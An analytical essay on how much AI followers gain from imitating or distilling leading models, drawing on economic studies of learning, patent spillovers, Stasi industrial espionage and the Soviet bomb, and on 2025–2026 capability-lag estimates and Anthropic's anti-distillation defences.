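OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares open-weight models with the leaders on a composite benchmark score, scaled so that the best model of each period scores 100. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the previous period, the first serious open-weight competitor had started 35.8 points behind.

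Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. But they also report that every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute (getting better answers by letting a model work for longer) by mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1. Some other developers might therefore have built reasoning models soon afterwards without OpenAI's example.

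Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Two weeks is very little time to design, test and carry out a new kind of training from scratch, so if the rumour is true, Anthropic had probably done most of the work already or knew more about o1 than OpenAI had announced.

Publishing research on an idea still costs much less than committing a large training budget to it. Reasoning was one of several directions a developer could have funded until OpenAI's o1 showed everyone that it worked at scale. DeepSeek's later experiments showed that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, so the company didn't necessarily need OpenAI's outputs. But the experiments can't show whether DeepSeek would have prioritized reasoning in 2024 if OpenAI hadn't gone first.

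The difference in training compute between o1 and R1 is almost no evidence of how much DeepSeek saved by knowing that reasoning models were possible. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added relatively little. If so, nearly all of the difference is between the base models, GPT-4o and V3.

Catch-up has since become faster. In the most recent period, which Cloutier and colleagues date from Claude Opus 4.5, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match that model and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Followers may have become better at copying, but larger budgets, cheaper training and more parallel work on the same ideas would also speed up catch-up. These lags also run from release dates, so they leave out the time between the end of training and release, which was 218 days for GPT-4.

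### When the follower would have arrived anyway

If a follower was already working on the same problem, the leader's example saves it only the difference between when it succeeds and when it would have succeeded alone. Suppose it matches the leader after 8 months and spends 5 units of money a month on experiments until then. If it would have needed 9 months alone, the example saved it one month and 5 units. If it would have needed 24 months, the example saved it 16 months and 80 units. In both cases the follower lags by 8 months and spends 40 units on experiments, so those two figures alone don't show how much the example saved.

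The Washington group was AlphaFold 2's nearest competitor at CASP14, but its second place doesn't show how long it would have taken to find attention and end-to-end training on its own. Similarly, publications from before o1 show that other companies were interested, but not how much they were about to spend. Someone with access to a company's internal plans from before o1 was announced could at least check whether it had already reserved the chips.

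RoseTTAFold and R1 are also both successes, which are more likely to be written about than failures. A developer that saw o1, spent heavily on copying it and failed would leave little public trace. An announcement therefore probably helps a typical follower less than these two cases suggest.

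## How economists have separated learning from others from the passage of time

Economists have had to estimate how fast factories, inventors and whole countries would have improved on their own. They often had better records than outsiders have on AI companies, but they still disagreed, mostly because firms improve for shared reasons as well as by learning from one another.

### Learning curves and the calendar

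In many industries, the cost of making a product falls as producers gain experience, which economists usually measure as the total quantity made so far. Energy and climate policy modelers use this relationship, called a learning curve, to predict how much cheaper a technology will become as more of it is built. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that learning is hard to separate from progress that would have happened anyway. Materials, machines and science improve for outside reasons while experience accumulates, so anyone who fits a curve to cost and experience alone will also credit experience with the savings from those improvements.

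The size of the error takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose experience *Q* grows at a rate *g* per year, and each 1% of extra experience cuts the unit cost *c* by *b*%. Costs also fall at a rate *h* per year for outside reasons. (Here *h* covers every outside cause, not only hardware as before.) Then

ln *c* = constant − *ht* − *b* ln *Q*

If experience grows steadily, ln *Q* is a constant plus *gt*, so *t* equals ln *Q* ÷ *g* plus a constant. Substituting for *t* gives

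ln *c* = constant − (*b* + *h*/*g*) ln *Q*

A regression of cost on experience that leaves out the date therefore estimates *b* + *h*/*g* instead of *b*.

In a hypothetical example, *b* is 0.1, outside progress cuts costs by 5% a year and experience grows by 25% a year (all rates are logarithmic). Costs then fall by 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.5% a year, and a third of that comes from learning. The regression estimate of *b* is 0.1 + 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.3, three times the true value. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth.

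| Growth of experience per year | True fall in cost per year | Estimated *b* (true value 0.1) | Implied saving per doubling of experience (true value 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.6 | 34% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 0.3 | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 13% |

The error is largest where experience grows slowly, because the same outside progress is then attributed to less experience. It also leads to bad predictions. A government that relied on the estimate of 0.3 and doubled the growth of experience from 25% to 50% would expect costs to fall by 15% a year, but they would fall by only 10%.

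If experience grows at a constant rate, adding the date to the regression doesn't separate the two effects, because experience and time rise together in a straight line and every way of dividing the credit fits equally well. The researcher needs cases where experience grew at different speeds. In the table, the cost of the product whose experience grows by 50% a year falls by 2.5 percentage points more than that of the product at 25%. Dividing 2.5 by the 25-point difference in growth gives the correct *b* of 0.1. This assumes that outside progress is equally fast for both products and that falling costs didn't make experience grow faster. They often do, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

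Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided this last problem by studying American military production in the Second World War. The government would have ordered more aircraft for the war whether or not they became cheaper. Lafond and colleagues attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time.

For an AI follower, the counterpart of experience is the material it has taken from the leader, which has probably grown along with hardware and public methods. This design would need several followers whose access to the leader grew at different speeds, for reasons unrelated to their own progress. Without that variation, estimates of the value of access will have the same error, as will any race model whose leakage rate is estimated only from how the gap closes.

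### Matched patents

A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so citations are a rough record of who may have learned from whom. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, used American patents to test whether knowledge spreads more easily between inventors who are close together. Counting local citations would not have settled this, because companies in the same industry often cluster together. Chip companies, for example, cluster in a few places, and chip patents mostly cite other chip patents, so many citations would be local even if being close did not help knowledge spread.

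For each citing patent, they therefore picked a control patent from the same technological class and about the same date that didn't cite the original patent. The controls show how often two patents would come from the same place just because the industry is concentrated there. Citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original more often than the controls did. The difference was particularly clear for metropolitan areas, and it faded as the original patents aged.

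A control patent resembles the non-imitating entrant because it belongs to the same field and period but does not cite the original. How good a control it is depends on how narrowly the researcher defines the field. American patents fell into about 400 broad classes and more than 100,000 subclasses, and Jaffe and colleagues matched on the broad classes. Suppose 10% of citing patents come from the same city as the original, compared with 4% of controls, so the apparent effect of being neighbours is 6 percentage points. If the original concerns a narrow technique practised mostly in that city, controls for the same technique might come from the city 9% of the time, which would reduce the effect to 1 percentage point.

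In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) repeated the analysis with control patents from the same subclass. The extra local citations within the United States disappeared, although inventors still cited patents from their own country unusually often. Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) published a reply in the same journal.

Finer matching has drawbacks. Close controls are harder to find, so a researcher has to drop more patents, and those that remain may be unusual. Inventors in one city may also work on the same narrow technique because they learned it from each other. Matching on the technique then removes some of the learning that the study is meant to measure. Matching AI companies on model design would cause the same problem if one of them had copied its design from the leader.

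Thompson (2006), another paper on the geography of citations, avoids the need to choose a control. Inventors list some of a patent's citations and the patent office's examiners add others. Comparing the two kinds within the same patent holds its field, date and location constant. An examiner's citation shows that an earlier patent was relevant, whereas an inventor's suggests that the inventor knew of it. Inventors' citations were 20% more likely than examiners' to come from the same country as the citing patent, and in the United States they were 25% more likely to come from the same state or metropolitan area. Some local effect therefore remains even in a very strict comparison. This doesn't establish that inventors learn from their neighbours, because an inventor can know of a neighbour's patent without having learned anything useful from it.

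Other researchers report results for several ways of matching patents to controls. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* applies the method to patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, follows the citations to each group for ten years, and chooses the controls using several measures of technological closeness.

The disagreement over controls is an example of the reflection problem, which the economist Charles Manski named in a 1993 paper. A person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them. Similarly, two firms that advance together may be learning from each other, or both may be responding to a new machine, a local university or a published discovery.

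The algebra is the same as for learning curves. Suppose public advances *s* move the leader's progress *L* and the follower's progress *F*:

*L* = δ*s*

*F* = β*L* + γ*s*

Here β is what the follower learns from the leader, and γ is what it gets directly from public advances. Since *s* is *L* ÷ δ, a regression of the follower's progress on the leader's gives a coefficient of β + γ/δ. If β is 0.2, γ is 0.6 and δ is 1, the coefficient is 0.8, and three quarters of the leader's apparent influence comes from public advances that affect both firms. Observing the firms for longer doesn't separate the two effects if they keep responding to public advances in the same way.

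To use matched controls on AI developers, a researcher would need a record of which methods each company took from which source, and a set of equally difficult methods that the company had no source for. AI companies publish nothing as systematic as patent citations, and there are few developers near the frontier to match.

### East Germany's intelligence files

One group of researchers had direct records of theft. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West delivered. The database, which survived the regime's collapse by luck, lists 189,725 items for 1968 to 1989, with dates, sources and keywords.

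The customers were state companies and research institutes, some of which submitted wish lists. In November 1986, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and informants supplied chip technology and a sample in the summer of 1988. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) take this account from the historian Kristie Macrakis and use the whole database to estimate how much such deliveries were worth.

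They sorted the items into 16 industrial sectors by keyword and compared the flow with productivity in East and West Germany. Their measure of productivity is total factor productivity (TFP), the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They then estimated, in simplified form,

change in ln(*A*ᵂ/*A*ᴱ) = ρ*S* + η*R* − θ ln(*A*ᵂ/*A*ᴱ) + sector effect + year effect

*A*ᵂ and *A*ᴱ are West and East German TFP, and the change is over the next three years. *S* is the number of stolen items received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. *R* is the difference between West and East in patent applications per million euros, a stand-in for ordinary research. The θ term allows for faster catch-up in sectors that are far behind.

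The study accounts for the passage of time mostly through the design of its comparison. Technical progress that helps a sector equally in both countries cancels out of the ratio. The sector effect removes each sector's long-run tendency to catch up or fall behind, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of East German industry at once. The remaining variation shows whether a sector caught up more than usual after receiving more stolen information than usual.

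In the 2017 version of the study, ρ is −0.049, so an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information (1.4 items per million euros) narrowed the logarithmic gap by about 0.07 over three years. The estimate changes little when Glitz and Meyersson leave out computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, or control for differences in imports.

But the Stasi chose its targets, which could distort the result. The estimate is too large if the Stasi sent more informants into sectors that were about to catch up anyway. It is too small if the Stasi sent them into sectors that were about to fall behind, or if a burst of West German invention both widened the gap and gave informants more to steal. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used only changes in the flow that the Stasi probably hadn't planned. One version predicts the flow from informants who were already active in 1970, holding their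 distribution across sectors constant, and gives −0.066. Another uses informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs, and gives −0.121. Both are larger in magnitude than the original estimate, but the differences aren't statistically significant.

They also checked whether the stolen items predicted how 18 other developed countries gained on West Germany. East Germany didn't share its information with them, so there should be no effect. Almost none of the 18 estimates is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of no effect. The estimates for Japan, Portugal and the United States are slightly larger than East Germany's −0.038, though too imprecise to mean much, and even the pooled estimate for all 18 countries, −0.015, has a margin of error wide enough to include −0.038. Better evidence is that stolen information predicted faster growth in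 East German productivity and had no visible effect on West Germany's.

Glitz and Meyersson simulated what East Germany would have achieved without spies by setting the flow of stolen items to zero from the start of the 1970s and projecting each sector forward with the estimated equations. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards, so in the simulation East Germany does more research of its own when it steals nothing. That extra research makes up for about a quarter of the loss.

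In the 2017 simulation without espionage, West German productivity at the end of the Cold War is about 207% above East Germany's, compared with an actual 189%. (The 2017 paper reports this as an increase of 6.3 percentage points, but 6.3% is the change in the ratio between the two countries' productivity.) The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), gives a larger effect, with the East-to-West ratio 13.3% lower without espionage. East Germany would then have needed about 15% more labour and capital for the same output, which is an imitation effect of 1.15, compared with 1.06 in the 2017 simulation.

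For computers and electronics alone, the 2017 simulation gives 1.28. Even in that sector, East Germany was further behind in 1989 than in 1972, so the thefts only slowed its relative decline.

The year effects absorb anything that affected every sector at once, so the simulation would miss any gain that stolen knowledge brought to all sectors, for instance through better computers. It would also miss any harm to all sectors. Macrakis thought there was a lot of such harm, and judged the programme a failure because secrecy hindered science and East Germany put its resources into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson confirm that espionage displaced ordinary research, but find that the country still gained overall.

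Two of their findings matter for judging imitation by the amount of material taken. From 1980, the Stasi graded many of the items, and the 2.8% of graded items it rated very valuable account for most of the estimated effect. The exact pattern is doubtful, though, because low-value items were apparently more useful than average ones. The benefit was also greatest in sectors already close to West German productivity, presumably because their engineers could use what they received.

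An equivalent study of AI would need a dated list of what each follower took, sorted by the capability it concerned, and a measure of progress for each capability. Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is a start, but it is a poor measure of value if a small part of the material provides most of the benefit. The effect of what East Germany took was also unusually easy to isolate, because Western embargoes and a closed border had shut down most of the legal routes by which technology spreads. An AI follower can still hire engineers, read papers and buy access to models.

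### Thefts that failed

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) uses another kind of control, companies that were targets of failed espionage. It covers 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies, 80% of them for China's benefit. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets to take to a new employer in Shanghai, but was arrested before he could deliver them.

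Kao and Tadepalli found that five years after a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. They found no such decline after failed attempts. This makes it less likely that spies were picking companies that were about to struggle, but doesn't rule it out, since a company that stops a theft may be better run than one that doesn't, and the data include only thefts that became public.

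Their results also suggest that theft can seriously harm the victim without saving the thief much, so a leader's loss is a poor measure of a follower's gain. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports in those industries showed no net gain. That is a large fall to attribute to a few disclosed thefts, and China may have targeted industries where American exports were going to shrink anyway.

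In AI, economists would compare followers that obtained a leader's material with followers that tried and failed. Companies that detect such attempts know of some cases, but for the comparison to work, they would have to disclose both the failures and the successes and identify the follower in each case.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous case of stolen technology, but it is a single case, with no sectors to compare. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. It was a close copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described in detail to Soviet intelligence in June 1945.

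In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviets would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. Counting from August 1945, when Stalin ordered a crash programme, these estimates imply that the bomb would have taken roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as long without espionage.

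Estimates like these depend on working out what would have delayed the programme. Soviet designers also had their own design, lighter and more powerful than the American one, which they tested in September 1951. This suggests that if they had never seen the American design, they might have had a working bomb about two years later than they did. The delay could have been longer, because they learned from building the copy, or shorter, because they could have spent that time on their own design.

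The supply of plutonium matters as much as the design. Uranium was scarce, and the first Soviet reactor that could make plutonium in quantity started only in 1948. If the plutonium for a bomb was going to be ready after 46 months, a stolen design would have saved 18 months for designers who needed 64 months unaided, but no time for designers who needed 44. Stolen information could also have sped up the reactors, so historians have to judge its effect on each part of the programme and work out which part would have finished last.

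Some of what the spies delivered soon became public. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, and a Russian translation appeared within months. The report described the main ways of producing the explosive material. A Soviet programme without spies would have had this report too, so stealing facts that appeared in it gave the programme a head start only until August 1945, when it was still small. Fuchs's account of implosion, the method of compressing plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb, remained valuable for longer because the report left implosion out.

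Every government also learned from the bombing that such a weapon worked. Stalin ordered the crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. The historians' estimates assume the Soviets would still have had that knowledge, so they measure something close to the imitation effect as defined here. Without the American bomb, the delay could have been far longer, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

A forecast is a poor substitute for this kind of reconstruction. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The gap of almost four years between that date and the actual test can't simply be attributed to espionage, because the CIA also knew little about Soviet uranium supplies or the scale of the effort. Later testimony has problems too, because Soviet physicists and intelligence officers publicly disputed the credit for the bomb in the 1990s, and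 both had reputations to protect.

To do the same for an AI company, a historian would need its internal schedules for research and chip deliveries. If the chips were going to arrive late anyway, a stolen method could have saved the company some experiments without helping it finish the model any sooner.

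## Comparing companies and watching what happens when access is cut

AI companies keep their research schedules secret, but anyone can test their released models and estimate how far each company is behind the leader. Analysts usually express this gap as a lag, the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. If copying matters, companies that copy more should lag less, and a company that loses access to the leader's outputs should fall further behind. Both predictions are hard to test because companies that differ in how much they copy also differ in money, chips and skill.

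### How far behind the followers are

Many estimates of the lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks and adjusts for the difficulty of each. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and found when the best American model had last scored about the same or worse. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

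A second analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, and finds that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the seven-month lag in the first analysis, because the second uses a looser test for catching up. It resamples the benchmark data many times and counts a follower as level with an older closed model if the follower wins in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the follower's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier figure for open-weight models was three months, so that lag had grown slightly.

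Averages like these also depend on how often followers release models, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Suppose each new model is four months behind at release. A follower that releases every six months then lags by seven months on average, while one that releases every two months lags by five.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gave it a provisional ECI of 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before K3.

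This is a backward-looking lag. A forward-looking lag is the time from when the leader reaches a capability to when the follower does, so for the leader's newest models it requires a forecast. scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April. If Chinese models stay on their trend, they will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. If Moonshot stays on its own trend, its lag will be 8.6 months, more than three of which had passed when Kimi K3 came out.

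The two kinds of lag are equal if leader and follower improve at the same steady rate. The forward-looking lag is longer here because Mythos Preview was a big jump. Estimates that put China five months behind and almost a year behind may therefore be based on the same models.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
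| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Forecast date for matching Mythos Preview | 11 (forward-looking) |

Other recent estimates are in the same range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* put China six to eight months behind after Kimi K3, and the Economist article in Hindustan Times, quoted earlier, put the gap at three to six months.

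All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leaders don't always release their best models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

### Why a steady lag doesn't reveal copying

Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that this steady lag fits a repeated cycle of distillation and release better than it fits independent innovation. But a follower can also keep a steady lag without copying, if it uses public methods and spends more each year to improve as fast as the leader.

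Suppose the leader gains 15 ECI points a year and the follower is 7.5 points, or six months, behind. The follower gains *p* points a year from its own work and from public progress. It also gains λ*G* points a year from the leader, where *G* is the gap and λ is the leakage rate, the share of the gap that passes from leader to follower per year. The lag stays constant if

*p* + λ*G* = 15

Very different followers satisfy this equation. The last column of the table shows how far behind each would be a year after losing all access to the leader, if nothing else changed.

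| Own progress per year | Gained from the leader per year | Leakage rate | Lag now | Lag a year after losing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 points | 2 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 13.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.2 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 15 points | 0 points | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |

All four followers have had the same steady lag, even though the first gets everything from the leader and the last gets nothing. We could tell them apart by their lag only if something interrupted the flow from the leader.

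This calculation probably overstates the damage from losing access, because a company that was cut off would put more effort into its own research. Glitz and Meyersson made the same assumption about East Germany.

A change in the lag is not much easier to interpret. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025, and suggested this might show when large-scale distillation began. scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate, and it infers the start of distillation from the faster improvement that distillation is supposed to explain. scaling01 also lists other explanations, including that followers may train for the skills the index measures and that the analysis looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

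### Followers that copied different amounts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had traced exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, with over 150,000 from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 13 million from MiniMax. MiniMax's total was almost ninety times DeepSeek's. If the amount copied determined performance, MiniMax should have been well ahead of DeepSeek.

The scores show nothing like that. The table uses Epoch AI's data to give the ECI of four companies' recent models at the time Anthropic published its counts.

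| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | V3.2 | 146.5 | 143–152 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 145–155 |
| Z.ai | Not named | GLM-5 | 146.6 | 144–153 |
| Alibaba | Not named | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 146.1 | 143–153 |

The four models are within about 2 points of each other, less than two months of progress at 15 points a year. MiniMax, which had the most exchanges, isn't among the four leading Chinese developers that scaling01 compares.

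The exchanges may have come too late to help these models, so the next generation is a better test. By late April, Moonshot's best score had risen by 3.4 points, Z.ai's by 3.3 and Alibaba's by 4.1. Moonshot gained about as much as Z.ai and less than Alibaba, neither of which Anthropic had named.

But those two companies are poor controls, because Anthropic has since accused both of distilling Claude, according to AI Under Heaven. Anthropic could count only the use of its own models that it detected. If three companies each collected 15 million exchanges but got them from different American providers, Anthropic's counts could differ ninetyfold. Such errors weaken any relationship between the counts and performance, so finding no relationship doesn't show that copying is useless.

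The companies that most need help may also copy the most. AI Under Heaven cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. Copying could then help every company that does it, even if the heaviest copiers remained the weakest.

The number of exchanges is a crude measure. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training, and Lambert considers ten times as much very reasonable. So the two companies may have collected about as much as they could use, and if they did, another million exchanges would add little.

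Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, which is probably right. DeepSeek trained its small Qwen models on R1 samples of about 5,000 tokens each. If the exchanges were that long, they would amount to less than a fifth of that training set, and a flagship model has less to learn from them than a small model does. Some of the exchanges used Claude to grade answers, which produces less text but can still guide reinforcement learning.

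Hindustan Times reports that by September Anthropic had found five Chinese companies collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. That is about 11 times the 16 million exchanges reported in February, or about half that if each exchange consists of two messages. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the February report didn't give a period, so the true growth could be much smaller. Kimi K3's lag of about five months in July suggests that the extra material hadn't brought Chinese companies much closer to the frontier. But American companies were also improving quickly, and the lag might have grown without that material.

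Comparing skills within one company is more promising. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had targeted agentic work, coding, data analysis and computer vision. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is strongest in much the same areas. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them for vision or agentic work, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. But in early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

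The same pattern appears across indexes. K3 lagged by less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index, 58% of which is agentic tasks and short coding problems, and by around five months on the broader ECI. Distillation would produce this difference, but so would a commercial decision to focus on the skills that customers pay for. Moonshot also chose which benchmarks to publish.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about Z.ai. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Z.ai took cybersecurity skills from American models for its GLM-5.3, which a US government centre rated the most capable open-weight model in that field. Testing whether copying explains the model's cybersecurity skill would require comparing its improvement there with its improvement in skills Z.ai had not copied.

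### A company that says it has stopped

ByteDance, a Chinese internet company, comes closest to being a follower that chose not to imitate. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. He reportedly said that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. According to Hindustan Times, he also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

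This testimony is useful because founders rarely volunteer that a decision has made their company's products worse, but it doesn't measure the ban's effect. Zhang could compare ByteDance with its rivals, but he couldn't see how it would have done if it had continued to distil. Blaming the ban also reflects better on the company than blaming its engineers.

It's also unclear when ByteDance stopped distilling. AI Under Heaven notes that the company had banned distillation of closed-weight models in 2023, after distilling from OpenAI's. If staff obeyed that rule, the July ban only stopped them from distilling open-weight models like DeepSeek's, which anyone may download. Its effect would then show what a follower loses without those models, not what it loses without access to Claude or GPT. If staff ignored the 2023 rule, they may ignore the July ban too.

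Comparing followers that distil with a company that refuses every outside teacher would overstate the effect of imitation, because that company gives up more than the non-imitating entrant, which may still use the next-best teacher. But ByteDance can still read its rivals' papers and hire their engineers, and some of what it learns that way will have come from American models, which would understate the effect.

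ByteDance also chose to abstain from distillation. Hindustan Times points out that it has other sources of revenue and can afford to offer inferior models for a while, which many of its rivals can't. A company with more money might outperform those rivals even without distilling. It might also abstain because it expects distillation to help it less than it helps them. Zhang's motives are uncertain too, since AI Under Heaven cites another report that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

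Even with a perfect control, a few months would be too short to see much. If half of a follower's yearly gain of 15 points came from the leader, losing access would leave it about 2 points behind where it would have been after three months, and 7.5 points behind after a year. The intervals for the Chinese models in the table above are 9 or 10 points wide. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a 2-point shortfall would still be hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference between two releases.

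### Before and after the October defences

When the leader cuts off access, followers can't choose whether to take part. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had reduced by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's written-out reasoning that distillers obtained, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic considers this reasoning the most valuable material for training another model.

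The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and it can't include collection that Anthropic fails to detect. If distillers found a route Anthropic doesn't monitor, the measured amount would fall even if the true amount hadn't. Part of the fall might also be only a return to normal after a recent surge. Hindustan Times mentions that a weakness discovered in August had exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that both companies have moved to fix it.

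A 90% cut can also leave a lot of material. At the rate reported in September, five companies were collecting 36 million messages a month. A tenth of that is 3.6 million a month, about as many as all the exchanges Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February. A 99% cut would leave 360,000 a month. Both estimates assume that messages fell in proportion to reasoning, which Anthropic didn't claim. The companies also keep what they have already collected, and can turn to other American providers or to open-weight models.

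The defences provide some evidence of how much followers value this material. Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue because of them, according to Hindustan Times, and companies presumably wouldn't pay that much for outputs they considered worthless. But the blocked networks also carried unrelated customer requests, so distillers accounted for only part of that revenue. A company's spending on data also shows only what it expected to gain.

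The lags in the earlier table cannot show the effect of the defences, because they all describe models released by July. Models released in October will have learned mostly from material collected before the cut. AI Under Heaven puts the usual delay between an American release and its Chinese equivalents at four to six months. On that schedule, the first models trained largely without the lost material would appear in early 2027.

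scaling01's forecast provides a baseline for judging them, because it predates the defences. It expected a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's score by 7 March 2027, with a 90% interval from late December to mid-June. If this happened two months late, in May, it would still be within the interval. A single late arrival would therefore prove little, and a convincing result would need several models from several companies.

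Chip controls cause a further problem because they are meant to slow the same companies. A June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power by smuggling chips, using hardware abroad and distilling. American officials and legislators have been acting against several of these practices at once. A House committee advanced a package of export-control bills on 22 April, the day before the White House issued its memo on distillation, according to Fudan University.

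Suppose both kinds of restriction tighten in the same autumn, and each reduces a follower's progress by 5 points over the next year. At 15 points of progress a year, the combined loss of 10 points adds eight months to the lag. Comparing the lag before and after would attribute all eight months to distillation, which accounts for only four.

The two effects may also not be additive. Losing access to a teacher model hurts a company with few chips more than one with many if copied data mostly replaces compute, and less if the data is useful only with plenty of compute.

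Finally, the leader's actions can change the lag. If American companies hold back their best models, the measured lag shrinks even though followers have made no extra progress. A before-and-after study should therefore track how fast followers' scores rise as well as how far behind they are.

### A test that could separate chips from copying

A better test would compare how much a follower's progress slows in different areas after it loses access to Claude. Distillation helps much more with coding, tool use and mathematics than with broad factual knowledge, so if losing access matters, progress should slow more in those skills. A general slowdown, for instance because the company has less money, would also slow progress in factual knowledge.

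However, chip shortages might not affect both groups equally. Companies train models to code and use tools largely through reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power. The test therefore needs at least one company that lost access to the leader's outputs while its chip supply stayed the same, and ideally another that had fewer chips but had never used those outputs. The table gives invented figures for how much each company's progress slows, in points over six months.

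| Company | Skills that distil well | Other skills | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost access and has fewer chips | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost access, same chips as before | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Has fewer chips, had no access to lose | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

An analyst who looked only at the first company's coding and tool use would attribute 6 points to the loss of access. Subtracting the company's slowdown in other skills reduces this to 3. The third company's results show that fewer chips alone account for 1 of those 3 points, which leaves 2 for distillation. The second company's results give 2 directly, so the estimates agree in this example. If they disagreed, the most likely reason would be that chips and copied data affect each other's value.

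Researchers would have to choose the skills before seeing the results, because almost any company improves faster at some skills than at others. They should also check that the two groups of skills were improving at similar rates before October. Private tests would be better than public ones, because a company that loses access to the leader's model may compensate by training harder for well-known benchmarks.

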